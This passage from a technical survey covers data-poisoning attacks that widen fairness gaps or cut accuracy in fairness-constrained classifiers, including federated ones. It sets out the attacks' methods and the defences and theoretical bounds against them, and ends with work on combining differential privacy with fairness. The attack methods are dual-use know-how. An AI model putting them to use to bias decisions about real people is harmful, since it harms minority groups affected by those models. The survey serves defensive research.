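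Chan and Tong's practical attack selects real people whom a stand-in model doesn't yet treat in this biased way and labels them to match their group. They tested it on naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, using three datasets with sex as the protected attribute. When there was as much poisoned data as clean data, the equalised-odds gap reached its maximum of 100 points in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points, so most owners would notice an attack at this ratio. The anchoring attacks reduced accuracy less, but they had little effect on decision trees and nearest-neighbour models and sometimes made them fairer.

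| Attack | Aim | Models attacked | Attacker's access | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Trained for equalised odds | Selects real records, may flip labels; knows the data, model and constraint | Ratio 10%, exact fairness: accuracy −16 points, gap 7 → 53 |
| Van and colleagues | Accuracy, disparity or a mix | Trained for equalised odds or demographic parity | The same, and may alter a feature | Ratio 10%, exact equalised odds: accuracy −12 points, gap 9.5 → 19 |
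| Solans and colleagues | Disparity | Unconstrained | Sets features freely within the normal range; can use a stand-in model | Wider gaps at a modest cost in accuracy; weaker on trees and forests |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Disparity, optionally accuracy | Unconstrained | Adds records that pass an outlier check; knows the clean data | Anchoring at ratio 100%: equalised-odds gap up to 67 points wider |
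| Chan and Tong | Disparity | Unconstrained, four types | Relabels real people with the help of a stand-in model | Ratio 100%: gap 16 to 83 points wider, accuracy −4 to −42 points |

### Which groups are easy to poison

Without a fairness constraint, a small group isn't necessarily easy to attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that make a model fail on one part of the population while it works normally for everyone else, and proved that under some assumptions no defence can stop them. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) examined what makes one such group easier to attack than another by measuring how much poisoned data it took to make a linear model misclassify half of a group, for 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset and over 12,000 in artificial data.

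The best predictor of how much poison an attack needed was how much a model would lose on the whole clean dataset if it got half of the targeted group wrong. When this loss is small, other people's data does little to stop the attacker from moving the decision boundary across the group. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the amount of poison needed. In one artificial dataset, two groups had similar sizes and lay about equally far from the boundary, but one took twice as much poison as the other.

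A fairness constraint changes this by making group size matter directly. It also weakens the resistance from the majority's data, since training will produce a model that makes errors on the majority if those errors help close the measured gap.

### How realistic the attackers are

A poison ratio of 10% of the whole training set can sound modest even when the attack is concentrated on one small group. *Fragile Giants*, a 2024 study of subpopulation attacks, measures poison relative to the clean records in the targeted group. By that measure, an attack on COMPAS that put all 211 poisoned records into the smallest cell would have a poison ratio of 139%. The cell's share of the training data would rise from 7% to 16%, and a developer who knew the usual proportions could notice the change by counting the records in each cell. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to use less poison or spread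 it across more cells, which would make the attack somewhat less effective.

The attackers in these experiments also know the clean data and the training settings. An insider might have both, but an outsider would need a stand-in model, and Solans and colleagues' transfer results come from unconstrained models. Ordinary data problems are much less harmful than a deliberate attack. When Chang and colleagues added randomly chosen hard examples to COMPAS, the exactly fair model's gap rose from 7 to 15 points, whereas the sampling attack raised it to 53.

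These studies used small models and tables of personal records. They don't establish whether poisoning affects a large neural network as strongly, because such a network might fit the poisoned records individually without changing its decisions about many other people.

Recent work has moved to *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, called a client, trains on its own records and sends the resulting model update to a server, which averages the updates. A malicious client can therefore send a biased update without altering any data. *EAB-FL* (2024) presents one such attack, which hides the bias in parameters that have little effect on accuracy. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, in which the malicious client minimises its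 ordinary loss minus a multiple of the fairness gap. This is fairness-constrained training with the sign of the fairness term reversed.

They tested the attack on Adult with several ways of combining the clients' models. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

| Method | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients | Accuracy, no attack → two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
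| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 70.8% → 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean, which drops extreme values | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| FairFed, which gives fairer clients more weight | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 70.8% → 71.4% |
| FairTrade, in which clients train with a fairness constraint | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 70.8% → 69.7% |

FairFed gave no protection, because it assigns nearly equal weights when the clients have similar data. FairTrade's gap quadrupled but stayed far below the others', so fairness-constrained training helped here. This is probably because each honest client measures the gap on its own records. The attacker can make the shared model less fair but can't add people to the cells that the honest clients' constraints depend on. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a way of combining models that is meant to contain such attacks.

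The protection came with a loss of accuracy when the clients' data differed sharply by protected attribute. With two malicious clients, plain averaging produced a gap of 98.6 points and an accuracy of 50.3%. FairTrade kept the gap to 8.5 points, but its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%.

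## Defences against poisoning that preserve fairness, and their limits

Poisoned data can do some damage that no training method can undo. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved how large this damage can be for models that should satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. In their setting, each training record has probability α of being open to attack, and the attacker can replace those records with anything. The attacker knows the training method, the rest of the data and the population it came from. If α is 1%, the poison ratio is α/(1 − α), or 1.01%.

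### Damage that no training method can avoid

Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population and $P_1$ the larger group's. For every training method there is some problem on which, with probability at least one half, the model is worse than the best available one by at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\,2P_0P_1\Big\}\ \text{in error rate and}\quad \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\,1\Big\}\ \text{in demographic parity gap.}$$

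For equal opportunity, the smaller group's share of positive cases takes the place of its share of people. With 1% corruption, and half of each group positive, the bounds in percentage points are:

| Smaller group's share | Extra error | Extra demographic parity gap | Extra equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 51 | 100 |

More data does not help. In the proof, a bank is in one of two possible worlds, which differ only in two rare types of applicant, each about 0.5% of the population. In the first world, one type belongs to the smaller group and repays, while the other belongs to the larger group and defaults. In the second world, the two types swap groups and outcomes. The bank must choose between two rules, each correct in only one world. The attacker fills the replaced records with rare applicants from the world the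 bank is not in. Both worlds then produce identical data, so the bank can only guess which rule is correct.

The example is extreme, because with a smaller group of 10%, even the correct rule has a parity gap of 94 points, compared with 100 for the wrong one. The bounds therefore describe what an attacker can achieve on the worst problem, and a typical lender may suffer much less.

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that the attacker can widen the parity gap without affecting accuracy. If 1% of the data is corrupted and the smaller group makes up 10% of it, the model can be as accurate as any available and still have a parity gap 5 percentage points wider than necessary.

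They then showed that a simple method, which minimises error plus a multiple of the gap on the corrupted data, does as well as possible up to a large constant factor. In the same case, with unlimited data and equal weight on error and gap, the method is guaranteed only to keep the sum of the two within 95 points of the best possible, while the lower bounds add up to 6.6 points.

### Why random decisions help

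*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy by letting the model randomise some decisions. The model usually follows an ordinary rule, but with probability *p* it ignores the applicant's features and approves with probability *q*. Both *p* and *q* can differ between groups.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of them in group 1, and half of each group repaid. A perfect rule, which approves only those who repaid, approves 50% of each group and so satisfies demographic parity. An attacker replaces ten random records with records of ten people in group 1 who look like defaulters. Group 1 now has about 99 real records and ten poisoned ones, and the perfect rule's measured approval rate for the group falls to 45.4%. If the bank's only other option is to approve everyone,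 it must do so to satisfy exact parity, which causes 500 errors. If the bank can randomise, it can keep the perfect rule and also approve a random 8.4% of the group 1 applicants that the rule refuses. This brings the measured rate back to 50% and causes only about four errors.

In general, the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is at most 2α/(1 − α), or 2.0 points at 1% corruption (α = 0.01). This is the same order as the loss that is unavoidable without a fairness constraint.

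Poisoning can reduce accuracy more under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. Suppose the attacker makes the ten records identical to group 1's defaulters but labels them "repaid". The perfect rule now appears to approve only 83% of group 1's reliable borrowers, but 100% of group 0's. Approving a few refused applicants at random no longer closes the gap, because the only refused records labelled "repaid" are the poisoned ones, and the bank can't tell them from real defaulters. The bank can approve everyone in group 1, which causes 50 errors, or refuse 17% of reliable borrowers in group 0, which causes about 76. The smallest possible loss is 5 points, or √α/2. Blum and colleagues proved that the loss under equal opportunity is never more than a constant times √α. Reducing corruption a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would cut the bound for demographic parity to 0.02 points, but the worst-case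 loss for equal opportunity could still be 0.5 points.

Under equalised odds, the loss need not shrink as α does. If group 1 makes up no more than 1% of the data, the attacker can add a copy of each of its records with the opposite outcome. No model can then distinguish group 1's reliable borrowers from its defaulters, so its true-positive and false-positive rates in that group are equal. The constraint forces the same rates on group 0, so the model does no better there than random guessing. The order of the three criteria fits the COMPAS experiments of Van and colleagues, in which models trained for equalised odds lost more than twice as much accuracy as models trained for demographic parity.

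These guarantees cover accuracy but not fairness to real applicants, because the model only has to satisfy the constraint on the corrupted data. In the demographic parity example, the bank would approve 54% of real applicants in group 1 and 50% in group 0. The guarantees are therefore compatible with Konstantinov and Lampert's bound on the fairness gap. Blum and colleagues describe the earlier work as proving a loss of accuracy that doesn't shrink with α, but the theorem above only establishes a loss in proportion to α. The fairness gap can stay large, though, when the smaller group's share is close to α.

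### Attacks on the record of who belongs to which group

An attacker may be able to change only the protected attribute, for instance by lying about it on a form. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) studies an attacker who can choose any share η of the training records and change the group recorded in them. It measures fairness as the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 is perfect.

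Suppose a model approves 2 of the 200 people in group 1 and 48 of the 800 in group 0, so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.17. If the attacker moves ten approved people from group 0 to group 1, the measured rates become 12 out of 210 and 38 out of 790. The ratio is then 0.84, and the model passes a test that requires 0.8. For a model that approves 100 people in group 1 and 480 in group 0, the same attack only raises the ratio from 0.83 to 0.88.

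Celis and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, requiring each group's approved members to make up a minimum share of the data. They assume this share is at least λ under the best fair model. If group 1 is 20% of the population and the best fair model approves half of it, λ is 10%. With η at 1%, the constraint would require a share of about 9% in the corrupted data, and the first model would fail because its share is only 1.2%.

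The resulting model's error rate is within 2η of the best fair model's, and its fairness ratio on real people is at most 8ητ/(λ − 2η) below the target τ. If λ is 10% and the target is 0.8, the ratio is guaranteed to be at least 0.73 when the corruption rate η is 0.1%. When η is 1%, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.8, so the ratio could fall to zero. Celis and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor without giving up much more accuracy. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who changes the features and outcomes of the chosen records.

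### Why ordinary cleaning fails

The usual defence is to remove records that look unusual, but records from a small cell look unusual too. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) examined a standard method that repeatedly trains a model and keeps the records with the lowest loss. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the smallest cell had the highest loss throughout training, so the method discards records from that cell most often. When they flipped some of the training labels, the method improved accuracy but widened both the demographic parity and equalised-odds gaps.

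Poisoned records can also be hard to tell from ordinary ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built *F-Attack* to show this in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*. The attack considers only records within a set distance of the centre of their class, and adds the one on which a stand-in model has the highest loss. It then updates the stand-in, penalising unfairness on clean data, and repeats the process. The chosen records are therefore difficult for fair models in particular, and lie closer to genuine members of their class than the records chosen by a standard attack.

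Xu and colleagues tested two cleaning methods on linear models trained for equal opportunity on the Adult income data. One removes records that are far from their nearest neighbours in the same class. The other, SEVER, removes records whose loss gradients differ most from the rest. The table gives accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates between men and women, in percentage points, at a poison ratio of 10%.

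| Cleaning | No attack | Poison recorded as women | Poison recorded as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1%, gap 3.8 | 76.8%, gap 4.4 | 79.3%, gap 19.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.4%, gap 4.8 | 65.5%, gap 4.9 | 69.5%, gap 10.5 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, gap 3.1 | 77.3%, gap 5.8 | 77.2%, gap 5.7 |

Under attack, the nearest-neighbour method lowered accuracy by at least 9 points compared with no cleaning. When the poisoned points were recorded as men, SEVER kept the gap from widening as much, preventing most of the increase, but accuracy was still 4 points lower than without an attack.

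### Training with a verified sample

Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds assume that the developer has no trusted data. In their example with two worlds, a single verified record of a rare applicant would show the bank which world it is in, and a random sample of 300 verified records would contain one with a probability of about 95%. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, use such a sample throughout training. Their method trains a classifier together with two other networks, called discriminators:

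1. The classifier predicts an outcome for each training record.
2. The first discriminator tries to infer the person's group from the prediction, as in adversarial debiasing.
3. The second discriminator receives training records with the classifier's predictions and verified records with their true outcomes, and tries to tell the two sets apart. The classifier learns to make both discriminators fail.
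4. Once the second discriminator is accurate enough, training gives less weight to the records that it finds least like the verified ones.

If poisoned data has trained the classifier to approve a type of applicant who usually defaults, its predictions for those applicants will not match the verified outcomes. The second discriminator can detect this mismatch, which pushes the classifier back towards the verified pattern.

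Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, all from one group and chosen to reduce accuracy. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates. Each entry gives the result on clean data and then on poisoned data.

| Training | COMPAS, ratio | COMPAS, accuracy | Adult, ratio | Adult, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | 0.777 → 0.794 | 68.2% → 61.2% | 0.825 → 0.741 | 82.6% → 80.1% |
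| Adversarial debiasing | 0.846 → 0.813 | 68.0% → 57.0% | 0.850 → 0.755 | 76.7% → 56.3% |
| Reweighting for label bias | 0.866 → 0.838 | 67.1% → 67.1% | 0.825 → 0.760 | 82.5% → 79.2% |
| Cleaning, then fairness penalty | 0.777 → 0.560 | 68.2% → 64.5% | 0.825 → 0.821 | 82.6% → 78.0% |
| FR-Train | 0.838 → 0.846 | 67.6% → 67.0% | 0.828 → 0.847 | 82.4% → 80.9% |

FR-Train lost little accuracy and no fairness on either dataset. Cleaning the data and then applying a fairness penalty was less reliable, even though the cleaning method used the same verified sample. On artificial data, accuracy was 52.9% with both steps and 76.0% with the penalty alone. On COMPAS, simple reweighting did as well as FR-Train, and slightly better when Roh and colleagues repeated the FR-Train runs with ten random seeds.

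On Adult, FR-Train has a good parity ratio but a large equal-opportunity gap. According to the published counts, it identified 272 of 385 high-earning women (71%) but only 837 of 2,265 high-earning men (37%). The defence preserved the criterion it was trained for, but the constraint itself favoured women, as in Rivas and Frank's experiments on the same data.

FR-Train can work with a verified sample that contains some errors. Roh and colleagues paid online workers three cents an answer to guess people's outcomes from their records, and combined up to 11 answers for each person. The combined answers were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which is right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. Replacing these answers with the true outcomes hardly changed FR-Train's accuracy, although the parity ratio on COMPAS rose from 0.85 to 0.90. The sample was 5% of the size of the training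 data. On artificial data, a sample 0.1% of the size of the training data, at most two examples, made the model worse unless the developer reduced the second discriminator's influence.

### Selecting records within each cell

The sample-selection method of 2021 needs no verified data. It keeps the idea of discarding high-loss records but limits how much of the selection each group can fill:

1. Rank all records by their loss under the current model.
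2. Starting with the lowest loss, add each record unless the selection is full or the record's group already has its permitted share of that outcome.
3. Train on the selection, with weights that give each cell its intended influence even if it has too few records.
4. Compare the losses of the groups, and slightly raise the permitted share of the group that is doing worse.

Suppose the bank has 100 records labelled "repaid", 80 from group 0 and 20 from group 1, and wants to discard ten. If group 1's records have the highest losses, ordinary cleaning could discard ten of them, halving the group. If the kept records must be 80% from group 0 and 20% from group 1, the bank would keep 72 and 18.

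The method adds records one at a time because finding the best selection exactly would take too long. Roh and colleagues found that it matched and sometimes outperformed FR-Train in tests with flipped labels on COMPAS, Adult and artificial data. But the developer has to know or estimate what share of the data is clean, and the method assumes that only the labels are wrong.

An attacker who can add records to the training data might exploit the last step. When Chang and colleagues poisoned COMPAS, most of the added records went into the smallest cell, and the fair models had trouble fitting them. The rising loss in that cell would make this method give the cell a larger share, and the method might then select more of the poisoned records.

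### Cleaning one cell at a time

*Robust Fair Classification* (RFC) is Xu and colleagues' answer to their own attack. Poison from F-Attack lies close to the centre of its class but may be far from the centre of its cell, so RFC looks for unusual records within each cell:

1. For each cell, subtract the average record and find the direction in which the remaining differences are largest.
2. Score each record by how far it lies along that direction. The records at each end, roughly the most extreme tenth, become a candidate set for removal.
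3. Retrain the fair model without each candidate set in turn.
4. Test each new model on a verified sample. Its score is its accuracy minus three times any unfairness beyond the permitted limit.
5. Permanently remove the candidate set that gave the best score, and start again.

With two groups and two outcomes, there are eight candidate sets, so each round requires eight new models. RFC evaluates each removal by its effect, so it is less likely than ordinary cleaning to discard a small group just for being unusual.

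The table shows accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap on Adult at a poison ratio of 15%. The adapted attack keeps poisoned records close to the centre of their cell to make them harder for RFC to find. "Robust optimisation" is designed for data with wrong labels or group records.

| Defence | No attack | Poison recorded as women | Poison recorded as men | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, gap 3.7 | 68.6%, gap 4.7 | 77.5%, gap 22.1 | 78.8%, gap 24.0 |
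| SEVER | 81.2%, gap 4.0 | 76.5%, gap 4.8 | 75.5%, gap 9.1 | 76.5%, gap 7.3 |
| Robust optimisation | 80.9%, gap 4.2 | 73.8%, gap 4.5 | 76.2%, gap 4.0 | 71.1%, gap 4.5 |
| FR-Train | 80.5%, gap 5.2 | 72.2%, gap 3.8 | 76.4%, gap 7.1 | 77.4%, gap 7.1 |
| RFC | 81.1%, gap 4.1 | 80.0%, gap 3.7 | 79.5%, gap 5.3 | 80.2%, gap 5.5 |

RFC lost less than 2 points of accuracy and kept the gap close to the 5-point target. FR-Train did much worse than in its own tests, where the attacker could only flip labels. The differences were smaller on COMPAS. When the poisoned data was recorded as African-American defendants at the same ratio, RFC had 64.5% accuracy and a 15.3-point gap, compared with 63.0% and 14.0 points with no defence.

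The theory behind RFC shows when it might fail. When a cell's clean records are normally distributed and outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one, the theory guarantees that the poisoned records will have higher squared scores on average only if their centre is at least 3.7 standard deviations from that of the clean records. Xu and colleagues argue that poisoned records closer than this do little harm. The guarantee also requires the cell to have more clean records than poisoned ones. The attack on COMPAS by Chang and colleagues could break this condition, because they had more records to add than the smallest cell contained.

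The verified sample may be least informative about the same cells. If it includes only 15 reliable borrowers from group 1, and the model approves 80% of such people, the approval rate measured on them will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. RFC could then keep or remove records because of chance differences. Finally, the adapted attack only avoids the scoring step. The experiments do not cover an attacker who knows the verified sample and could choose poison whose removal would not improve the model's score.

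### Limiting the influence of each record or client

A developer can limit how far any record moves the model, as DP-SGD does with clipping and noise, instead of trying to identify poisoned records. The privacy guarantee covers one record. With *k* poisoned records, an outcome can become up to $e^{k\varepsilon_{priv}}$ times as likely, ignoring δ. At a strict privacy budget of 0.1, this limit is 1.6 times for five poisoned records and 148 times for 50. The formal protection therefore weakens quickly as poisoned records are added, although clipping may still help in practice.

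Clipping shortens every long gradient, including those of real people whom the model fits badly. These people often belong to small groups. Suppose 90 people in group 0 each have a gradient of +0.5 and 10 people in group 1 each have a gradient of −4. The groups' totals, +45 and −40, nearly balance. With a clipping threshold of 1, group 1's total shrinks to −10, so group 0 mostly determines the model's update.

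Clipping also does not stop an attacker from exploiting the fairness constraint. The gradient of a penalty such as $\lambda q^2$ is $2\lambda q\nabla q$, where *q* is the measured fairness gap. If poisoned records create a false gap, they still strengthen the penalty for everyone, even if clipping limits each person's contribution to a step. No one appears to have directly tested clipping as a poisoning defence for fairness-constrained models.

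In federated learning, the server can limit each client's influence through *robust aggregation*, for example by dropping the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Suppose five banks send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −2.0 for one parameter. The plain average is 0.4, while the trimmed average is 0.97. Trimming has worked if the last bank is malicious, but if it is an honest bank whose customers are mostly from group 1, trimming has removed the only update that represents them. The server can't distinguish these cases from the updates alone.

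In the best available measurement, from the attack by Kasyap and colleagues, a trimmed average more than halved the damage from two malicious clients but did not reduce the large parity gap that existed without them. Averaging rules designed for fairness can create a new weakness, because a client can gain influence by pretending to be fair. *Fairis* describes such rules as an attack surface in their own right and notes that a recent survey of dozens of methods for fairness in federated learning does not address it.

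Adversarial training can weaken some poisoning attacks as well as evasion attacks. Duddu and colleagues describe defending against the two as aligned aims, since both involve suppressing unusual inputs. They report that adversarial training suppresses backdoors that developers plant as watermarks to prove they own a model, though watermarks made with perturbations larger than the training radius can survive. An attacker's backdoor could presumably survive the same way.

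Adversarial training could make poison more effective when it has a wrong label and no trigger, especially in a cell with few genuine records to offset it. The training perturbs each record but keeps its label, so if a poisoned record falsely labels a typical defaulter as having repaid, the model learns to approve everyone within the training radius of that record. In the closest test with protected groups, by Zeng and colleagues on celebrity photographs, adversarial training removed only part of the parity gap that poisoning had caused.

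## Combining differential privacy with fairness constraints

Differential privacy gives everyone in the training data the same privacy guarantee, but some groups can lose much more accuracy than others. DP-SGD trains a private model by clipping each person's gradient and adding noise. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues were among the first to show that it reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. A developer who wants a model to be both private and fair therefore often has a wider accuracy gap between groups to close, and has to measure that gap without revealing much about anyone in the data.

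### How clipping widens a gap

Clipping appears to be a main cause. It most reduces the influence of small groups with large gradients, as it does when used against poisoned data. The average gradient then turns towards the direction that suits the majority, a problem called gradient misalignment. Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, credit this explanation to Tran, Dinh and Fioretto and to Esipova and colleagues.

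Suppose a batch contains eight borrowers from group 0, each with a gradient of (0.6, −0.3), and two from group 1, each with a gradient of (0, 4). With a clipping threshold of 1, group 0's gradients stay the same and group 1's shrink to (0, 1). The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.1, before any noise is added.

| | Average gradient | Change in loss, each group 0 borrower | Change in loss, each group 1 borrower |
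|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.48, 0.56) | −0.012 | −0.224 |
| Clipping | (0.48, −0.04) | −0.030 | +0.016 |

Clipping turns the update by 54 degrees. The model now improves faster for group 0 than it would without clipping, but gets worse for group 1, which needed the most improvement. Dividing every gradient by 4 would also meet the threshold and would keep the original direction, but the update would be a quarter as long with the same amount of noise.

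Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, measured how differential privacy affects attempts to reduce group disparities, using photographs, text and speech. In one task, a network predicted hair colour from about 163,000 celebrity photographs, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. They compared ordinary training with *group-robust* training, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The table shows results without privacy and with a privacy budget of about 1. The gap is the difference between the best- and worst-performing groups, defined by hair colour and sex for the photographs and by the author's age and sex for the blog posts.

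| Task and training | Overall score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ordinary | 95.4% → 93.2% | 55.6 → 77.0 |
| Hair colour, group-robust | 95.3% → 87.3% | 51.4 → 5.6 |
| Topic of blog posts, ordinary | 69.9% → 64.8% | 10.8 → 13.6 |
| Topic of blog posts, group-robust | 69.2% → 63.0% | 7.8 → 7.7 |

With ordinary training, privacy widened the hair-colour gap by 21 points but lowered overall accuracy by only 2, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the harm. With group-robust training, privacy almost closed the gap. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the network from overfitting, and that group-robust training needs this to work well.

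They report that differential privacy narrowed the gap in four of five datasets under group-robust training, but the evidence is uneven. The change for blog posts is far smaller than the variation between runs. On a small set of American product reviews, the overall score fell from 90% to 34%, so a small gap there is weak evidence of fairness because the model performs poorly for every group.

Hansen and colleagues used pretrained networks for all the photograph and text tasks, and privacy still widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training. Starting from a model pretrained on public data improves the accuracy of private training, and it may also have limited the widening here, but they did not compare these networks with ones trained from scratch on the same data.

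Soleymani and colleagues change the clipping step in their method, SoftAdaClip. They multiply each gradient *g* by $\tanh(C/\lVert g\rVert)$, a factor that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the gradient gets longer. With a threshold of 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 shrink to 0.79 and 0.82, whereas ordinary clipping shortens both to 1. SoftAdaClip also adjusts the threshold during training so that a chosen share of gradients falls below it.

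The smoothing does little for people whom the model fits very badly, because it shrinks gradients of length 4 and 100 to nearly the same length, 0.98 and 1.00. In the batch above, it would only halve the increase in group 1's loss. In the SoftAdaClip experiments, smoothing with a fixed threshold did not consistently narrow the gaps, and an adjustable threshold without smoothing was not significantly better than DP-SGD. Combining smoothing with an adjustable threshold gave the smallest gap in seven of nine comparisons, on the Adult income data and two sets of hospital records, with a privacy budget of 8.

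Those gaps are differences in total loss, so they depend partly on group size and shrink when the loss falls for everyone. A comparison of average losses on Adult is less encouraging. SoftAdaClip had a smaller gap between men and women than the method of Esipova and colleagues (0.17 against 0.21), but its average loss was higher for both women (0.36 against 0.18) and men (0.53 against 0.39).

### What the impossibility results rule out

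Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that a model trained with pure differential privacy (δ = 0) can satisfy exact equal opportunity only if it is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same decision. Agarwal proved a similar result for equalised odds in 2021.

If a bank's training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy and always returns a fair model, it can only return models that give everyone the same decision. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record can make a particular model less likely, but only by a limited factor, so a model that was possible before the change is still possible after it. Changing records one after another can turn any dataset into any other, so a model that is possible for one dataset must be possible for all of them. But for any model that approves some people and refuses others, there is a dataset in which it approves all of group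 0's reliable borrowers and none of group 1's. A procedure that always returns a fair model can't return this one from that dataset, so it can't return it from any dataset.

This proof depends on the difference between a zero probability and a tiny one. With a privacy budget of 1, changing 1,000 records can make a model $e^{1000}$ times less likely, so in practice it would never appear. Hansen and colleagues note that the result also covers very small gaps. For models that make fixed decisions, the proof rules out any limit on the gap below 100 points, but only if the limit must hold with certainty. It doesn't apply to a procedure that keeps the gap small with a probability of 99.9%, or to DP-SGD, where δ is above zero.

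Mangold and colleagues (2023) bounded how much privacy can change a model's fairness. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, explain that the bound covers fairness measures that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the fairness gap can change as the model changes. For example, if moving the parameters by 0.01 can change the gap by at most 2 points, a private model at a distance of 0.03 from the non-private one has a gap within 6 points of the non-private model's. The bound is useful only when the two models are close, and if the non-private model is unfair, the private one may be too.

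### Making a group penalty private

DP-SGD works because the ordinary loss is a sum with one term per person, so clipping a person's gradient limits that person's influence. A group penalty can't be split this way because it depends on group averages. Suppose the average predicted probability in a batch is 0.5 for group 0 and 0.3 for the five people in group 1. If someone in group 1 with a probability of 0.7 leaves, the average for the other four drops to 0.2 and the gap *q* between the groups grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Each person's gradient from the penalty λ*q*² has *q* as a factor, so one departure raises that factor by half for everyone in both groups. Clipping can't prevent this, nor can it stop poisoned records from creating a false gap.

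Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, make the penalty private in two steps. Both steps are based on Lagrangian duality, the multiplier approach that Rivas and Frank also use. For each group, the penalty is the absolute difference between the group's average and the overall average, times the group's multiplier.

1. To update the model, they clip each person's contribution to a group's average gradient at *C* and add noise to the gradient of the penalty.
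2. After each pass through the data, they clip each person's contribution to the measured gap and add noise before using the gap to update the multipliers.

The noise in the first step is proportional to a bound on how much moving one person to another group can change the gradient:

$$\frac{2C\lambda_{max}}{n_{min}-1},$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest permitted multiplier and $n_{min}$ is the size of the smallest group in the batch. With *C* and $\lambda_{max}$ both equal to 1, this is 0.01 if the smallest group has 201 people and 0.1 if it has 21. Fairness for small groups therefore requires much more noise.

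The method protects only each person's group. Someone studying the trained model could still learn about the incomes or repayment records in the data, which DP-SGD would also protect. In return, the ordinary loss needs no noise, because it doesn't use the group. The table shows accuracy and the gap in percentage points at a privacy budget of 1. The middle column shows a fair training method without privacy.

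| Data and criterion | Smaller group | Ordinary | Fair | Fair and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity | 14,500 | 84.8%, gap 18.1 | 78.9%, gap 4.4 | 79.9%, gap 1.9 |
| Income, equalised odds | 14,500 | 84.8%, gap 9.4 | 84.0%, gap 4.2 | 84.1%, gap 4.4 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 1,200 | 68.3%, gap 12.1 | 64.3%, gap 4.8 | 66.7%, gap 9.8 |
| Bank deposits, demographic parity | 900 | 80.0%, gap 29.9 | 77.2%, gap 3.0 | 79.3%, gap 12.6 |

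On the income data, the private method was as fair as the non-private one. On the two smaller datasets, it left a gap at least twice as large, so the combination would not count as effective there. This fits the formula, since the smaller groups in those datasets are less than a tenth the size of the one in the income data. The private models were also slightly more accurate, probably because the noise kept them from fully satisfying the constraint. Tran and colleagues saw the same pattern when they loosened the privacy budget, with the gaps shrinking and accuracy falling a little.

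The true privacy budgets are probably higher than stated, because the proof sets too low a limit on one person's influence. If nine people in a group of ten have a gradient of +1 and the tenth has −1, the average is 0.8. Moving the tenth person to another group raises it to 1.0, a change of 0.2, but the limit in the proof is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The proof also doesn't account for cases where moving one person reverses the sign of a small gap, which reverses the gradient of the whole penalty.

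Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, rewrite the penalty so that it does split into one term per person. The idea is easiest to see with a squared gap:

$$q^2=\max_w\,(2wq-w^2).$$

If *q* is 0.2, the best *w* is also 0.2, and the right-hand side is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, which matches the left-hand side. When the developer knows the groups' shares of the data, *q* is an average over people. Each person in group 0 contributes their predicted probability divided by group 0's share, and each person in group 1 contributes the negative of their predicted probability divided by group 1's share. Once *w* is fixed, each person's term depends only on their own record, so limiting each term also limits each person's influence.

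Their actual penalty can handle several groups and several outcomes:

$$\sum_{j,a}\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=j,A=a)^2}{\Pr(\hat Y=j)\,\Pr(A=a)}-1 .$$

It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. For the bank in the earlier examples, which approves 56% of group 0 and 36% of group 1, it is 0.040. Training alternates between two noisy steps. One changes the model to reduce the objective, and the other changes a matrix, which plays the role of *w*, to increase the objective.

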